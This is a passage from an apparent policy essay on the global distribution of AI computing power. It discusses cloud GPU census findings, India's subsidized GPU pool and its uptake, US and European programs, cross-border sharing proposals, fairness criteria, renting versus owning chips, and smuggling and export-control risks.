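| V100 only ("Compute South") | 13 | Brazil, Mexico, Malaysia, South Africa, Taiwan |
| None ("Compute Desert") | All others | Finland, Poland, Kenya, United Arab Emirates |

Cloud experts interviewed by Lehdonvirta and colleagues explained why chips for training models are concentrated in fewer places than chips for running them. A developer in Chile can send a training job to the United States and download the finished model with little loss of performance, so cloud companies keep their best chips in a few places. A voice assistant has to respond quickly, so it works better on servers near its users. Countries therefore differ in what they can do with their chips as well as in how many they have. According to the study, a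 country with only older chips can regulate which models run on its servers but has much less influence over how developers train them.

The word "inference" may make the middle group sound better off than it is, because these countries mostly had old chips rather than chips designed for inference. The V100, for example, has at most 32 gigabytes of memory, so a 70-gigabyte model would need at least three of them.

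Another major limitation is that the method records whether a type of chip is available but not how many there are. The census found 27 regions with GPUs in China and 22 in the United States, although Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about seven times as much computing power. The census also left out Google's own AI chips, private clusters and government supercomputers. It therefore placed Finland in the "desert" even though Finland hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 GPUs. Even Taiwan, the home of TSMC, was in the middle group. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* adopts the method because its data are public and cheap to collect, but warns against treating the results as a measure of success.

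Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu's later study, *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), covered nine cloud companies, including three European ones. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of 225 cloud regions had AI chips. Those 132 regions were in 33 countries. Twenty-four of the countries had chips for training, and nine had chips only for inference. Brazil was the only country on the list from South America, and South Africa was the only one from Africa. The earlier census had also found V100s in Argentina, Chile and Peru. The researchers may have stopped counting the oldest chips, so comparing the two studies is not a reliable way to measure change over time.

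The later study also covered who owns the data centers and who designed their chips. American companies operated 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. The European Union hosted 27 regions, so non-European companies ran most of them. Nvidia supplied most of the chips everywhere.

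### Four programs

| Program | Computing power | What users pay | Who can use it | Favored uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI pool | 38,231 GPUs (March 2026) | About ₹65 (roughly 75 cents) per GPU-hour on average | Indian start-ups, small firms, researchers, public bodies | Indian foundation models, local languages, public services |
| US National AI Research Resource pilot | Time on federal supercomputers and donated cloud credits | Nothing | Researchers and teachers in the United States | Research on safe and trustworthy AI, science, teaching |
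| LUMI | 11,912 GPUs | Nothing for public research | Mainly European researchers, with some time for companies | Open scientific research |
| American AI Exports Program | No fixed amount | Commercial prices, sometimes with US government financing | Foreign buyers | The buyer's choice, within export controls |

The American pilot began in January 2024 and depends heavily on donations. Microsoft, for example, pledged $20 million in cloud credits, enough to pay for about 570 GPUs for a year at $4 per GPU-hour. A federal task force had recommended $2.6 billion over six years for the full version, which would still be small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies spend on AI data centers every year.

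LUMI is less powerful than its number of GPUs suggests. By AMD's published figures, each one performs 383 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

11,912 × 383 × 16 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 4,600 H100s

Europe has since built bigger machines, including JUPITER in Germany, which has about 24,000 chips of the H100's generation. But Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) finds that the largest private clusters are bigger than most national supercomputers.

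Africa has no comparable program. Its AI start-ups have raised $803 million since 2019, according to ORF Middle East, less than the $1.25 billion that India budgeted for its national program. In 2025 Cassava Technologies announced plans to install about 12,000 Nvidia GPUs in five African countries, starting with 3,000 in South Africa. The chips would be closer to African users but not necessarily affordable, because Cassava is a private company that has to earn back its costs.

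The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025, promotes exports of "full-stack" packages of chips, data centers, models and applications. Groups of American companies propose the packages, and the government can support those it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. CSET describes the full-stack strategy as a way to lead in AI at home and export American technology. A foreign government may get a working system sooner by buying a package, but it must be able to pay and will depend on American suppliers afterward. The Commerce Department runs the program and also decides on export licenses, so one part of the department may promote a sale that another part has to review.

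### India's national pool

India's program is the best documented of the four. The government does not own most of the chips. It invites data-center companies to bid an hourly price for each type of GPU, then pays part of the user's bill. In early 2025 the average winning price was about ₹115.85 per hour, 42 percent below market prices, according to a Rajya Sabha (2025) reply from India's upper house of parliament. Another reply (2025) says the government would pay up to 40 percent of eligible users' costs. With the full subsidy, the average price would be

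115.85 × 0.6 ≈ ₹70 per hour

which is close to the ₹65 that officials usually give. The Morung Express' *IndiaAI Mission* reports a price of ₹92 for an H100 in July 2025, a little over a dollar.

To qualify, researchers need an h-index of at least 5 (five papers with at least five citations each) or a similar record, according to Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026). Start-ups need official recognition and experience in AI. The portal automatically approves requests for less than 5,000 GPU-hours (about 26 days on an eight-GPU server) once a month. A committee reviews larger requests.

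The government also rations computing by use. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reports that the government pays the full cost of computing for companies training foundation models (general-purpose models that others can adapt), but only 40 percent for inference and applications. Yet the article's own example, Sarvam, a start-up that builds models for Indian languages, received 4,096 H100s and a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore toward a cost of ₹246.71 crore (a crore is 10 million), which is 40 percent rather than the full cost.

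The remaining ₹148 crore may be an investment. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports that the government would get shares in return for subsidized computing, in a funding round that valued the company at $1.5 billion. The ₹148 crore is about $16 million, or 1.1 percent of that valuation, which fits the reported stake of 1 to 2 percent.

By March 2026 the Indian government had approved 190 projects, including 78 from public bodies, 76 from start-ups and small firms, and 27 from academic researchers, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38000 GPUs* (2026). ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that the total had reached 237 by August. The government had also chosen 20 proposals for foundation models, and several models had already been released, including two from Sarvam and a multilingual family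 called BharatGen.

It is hard to tell how much of the pool people use. In February, Takshashila Institution counted just over 300 users and 15,114 GPUs in use, about 40 percent of the total. In August the government said it had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours, which would keep the whole pool busy for only ten days:

9,318,000 ÷ 38,231 ≈ 244 hours

The total of 9.3 million approved GPU-hours presumably leaves out the foundation models, and perhaps much else. Sarvam's grant alone would cover about 17.6 million GPU-hours at the bid price of ₹140 an hour for an H100. The official portal, IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users*, lists ₹1,326 crore in subsidies, or more than ₹1,400 for each approved hour.

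In October a senior official said there was "not enough uptake" in India, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The government therefore planned to let suppliers rent their GPUs to anyone in the world at commercial prices. Two weeks later, Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reported that Indian companies were waiting three to six months for GPUs. The payments company Juspay could afford more GPUs but could not get them.

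Both reports can be true if the pool doesn't offer what these companies want. In Singh's *India's AI compute race* (2026), the consultant Abhijeet Kate complains that leases are limited to seven days, which could interrupt a fine-tuning run. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research company at the Indian Institute of Science, says that many of the GPUs suit inference better than frontier training, and points to past breakdowns at a public supercomputer. His point about the GPUs is surprising because H100s made up 69 percent of the first round, but later rounds may have added weaker chips. Paperwork is probably also part of the problem. The Takshashila Institution proposes giving users vouchers to spend at any cloud company with compatible software, on condition that they publish the resulting models and data.

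The government is instead taking on more of the suppliers' risk. In a new round for 10,000 GPUs, it plans to buy five years of computing time in advance and allocate it as people apply, so the public would pay for idle chips if demand stays low. At the earlier average price of ₹115 an hour, buying all of that time would cost about ₹5,000 crore, nearly half the mission's budget.

Nishant Sahdev argues in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026) that the mission should fund data in Indian languages, because computing gets cheaper without government help. He is right about the long-run trend, but the median price of renting an H200 rose by a quarter during 2025. His case for data is still good, because foreign companies have little reason to record a language whose speakers can't pay for the product.

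### Proposals for sharing across borders

In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a United Nations advisory body proposed a global fund that would collect money and donated computing time for countries that lack them. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called for such a fund with a target of $3 billion. At $25,000 each, that could buy 120,000 H100s, or 0.6 percent of the world's computing power. This would be a big improvement for African universities but would hardly change how computing power is divided among countries.

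The summit also produced a voluntary charter on spreading access to AI. Neither the charter nor the $3 billion target committed any country to pay for shared chips. Most of the public money so far has gone to national programs like India's or regional ones like LUMI.

Other proposals would require less from rich countries. *Programmable Sovereignty* suggests that countries outside the United States and China pool enough computing power to have a fallback if a foreign supplier cuts them off. Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country works out where it depends on others and finds additional suppliers. This is cheaper than building everything at home, but diversifying is difficult because Nvidia designs most of the chips and one Taiwanese company makes them.

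### What fair access could mean

Guaranteeing each qualified researcher a minimum amount of computing time, like India's automatic 5,000 hours, is a better standard of fairness than dividing chips among countries by population. Dividing 20 million H100-equivalents that way would give each country one for every 410 people. India would have about 3.5 million, more than 90 times the number of GPUs in its national pool. But chips are useful only with electricity, engineers and data, and India is having trouble finding enough work for the GPUs it already has.

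People could instead have equal access to what the chips produce. A clinic in Ghana needs a reliable model more than an H100, and it can use the model over the internet. BIS relied on this argument when it set country quotas in the diffusion rule. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, agrees in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that smaller countries and companies benefit as AI spreads, but says that scale and proprietary technology put them at a disadvantage. People who rely on cloud services, however, leave the provider to decide which languages work well, what the service costs and when to withdraw it.

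A third view gives priority to those who bear the risks of AI. They might include speakers of languages in which models make more mistakes, hospitals that face AI-assisted cyberattacks, or towns whose water and electricity supply a data center. Subbarao comes close to this view when he proposes that India give the first allocations, with the least paperwork, to researchers in multilingual AI and safety. Hari Balaji, a consultant at EY India, takes the opposite view in Singh's article and would concentrate the GPUs on a few strong teams because scale matters so much for frontier models.

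Balaji's approach makes sense if the aim is one competitive Indian model. But when the program had about 34,000 GPUs, it had paid out roughly ₹112 crore in total. If that included Sarvam's subsidy, Sarvam had received 88 percent of the money. Giving priority to those most at risk would spread a small public pool more widely, though it has limits as a general rule. Everyone would suffer from the worst misuse of AI, so the rule cannot rank claims based on that danger, and people living beside a data center might prefer lower electricity bills to GPU time.

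### Whether renting is as good as owning

For many purposes renting is better. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) points out that most developers cannot practically build and maintain their own data centers. An H200 cost American buyers about $32,000 at the start of 2026, while renting one cost about $4 an hour:

32,000 ÷ 4 = 8,000 hours

A company that runs the chip constantly would recover its price in 11 months, not counting electricity, staff or the rest of the server. A university lab that used it a tenth of the time would need nine years, and the chip would be obsolete by then.

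OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier with rented chips, but they sign contracts worth billions of dollars, so their suppliers have good reason to keep them happy. Small customers have less influence. ICLE, a think tank that opposes European ownership rules for computing, notes that AI labs and big cloud companies have already reserved much of the rental capacity through multi-year deals. Rahul Agarwalla, an Indian investor, told Business Standard that three-year commitments were a better way to secure capacity, but that start-ups struggle to forecast what they will need.

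Renting also leaves the customer exposed to another country's decisions. An American cloud company must obey American law wherever its data centers are, including warrants for data stored abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data-center projects outside the United States, finds that American companies operate 48 percent of them by investment value. Several companies now promise more local control through services they sell as "sovereign." Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these services increase control over data and infrastructure, but often change the form of a country's dependence without ending it.

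Owning chips helps most with services that a country cannot do without, such as a hospital network's diagnostic models. The owner can keep running an open-weight model even if a foreign company closes its account, but still needs Nvidia for replacements and software updates. A middle-income country could sensibly own enough chips to keep essential services running and rent the rest, especially for occasional large training runs.

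### Wider access and dangerous uses

Wider access conflicts most clearly with security when recipients pass the chips on to others. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, is 17 times the number of GPUs in India's pool. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

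Tighter rules for such countries also affect honest buyers. Brazil, the only South American country with AI chips in the later cloud census, now falls under the November 2026 license requirement, which favors American-owned data centers over local ones. That could make ownership more unequal even if the number of chips in Brazil kept growing.

Exemptions for small users resolve part of the conflict. At 40 percent of peak speed, 5,000 hours on an H100 amounts to about 7 × 10²¹ operations. A developer would need nearly 14,000 such grants to reach the diffusion rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. India can therefore approve these requests automatically with very little risk that someone will use the computing time to train a frontier model. Sarvam's grant would provide about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a quarter of the threshold, so a committee has good reason to review it closely.

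Even a small grant of computing time can be misused, because fine-tuning an existing model for a cyberattack takes little computing power. A public pool is somewhat easier to oversee than an ordinary chip sale, because applicants have to identify themselves and describe their project before they get any time, and the government can refuse to renew a grant. India will lose some of that oversight if its suppliers start renting GPUs to customers around the world. The suppliers would then have to check those customers themselves, partly to find any large Chinese rentals that need an American license.
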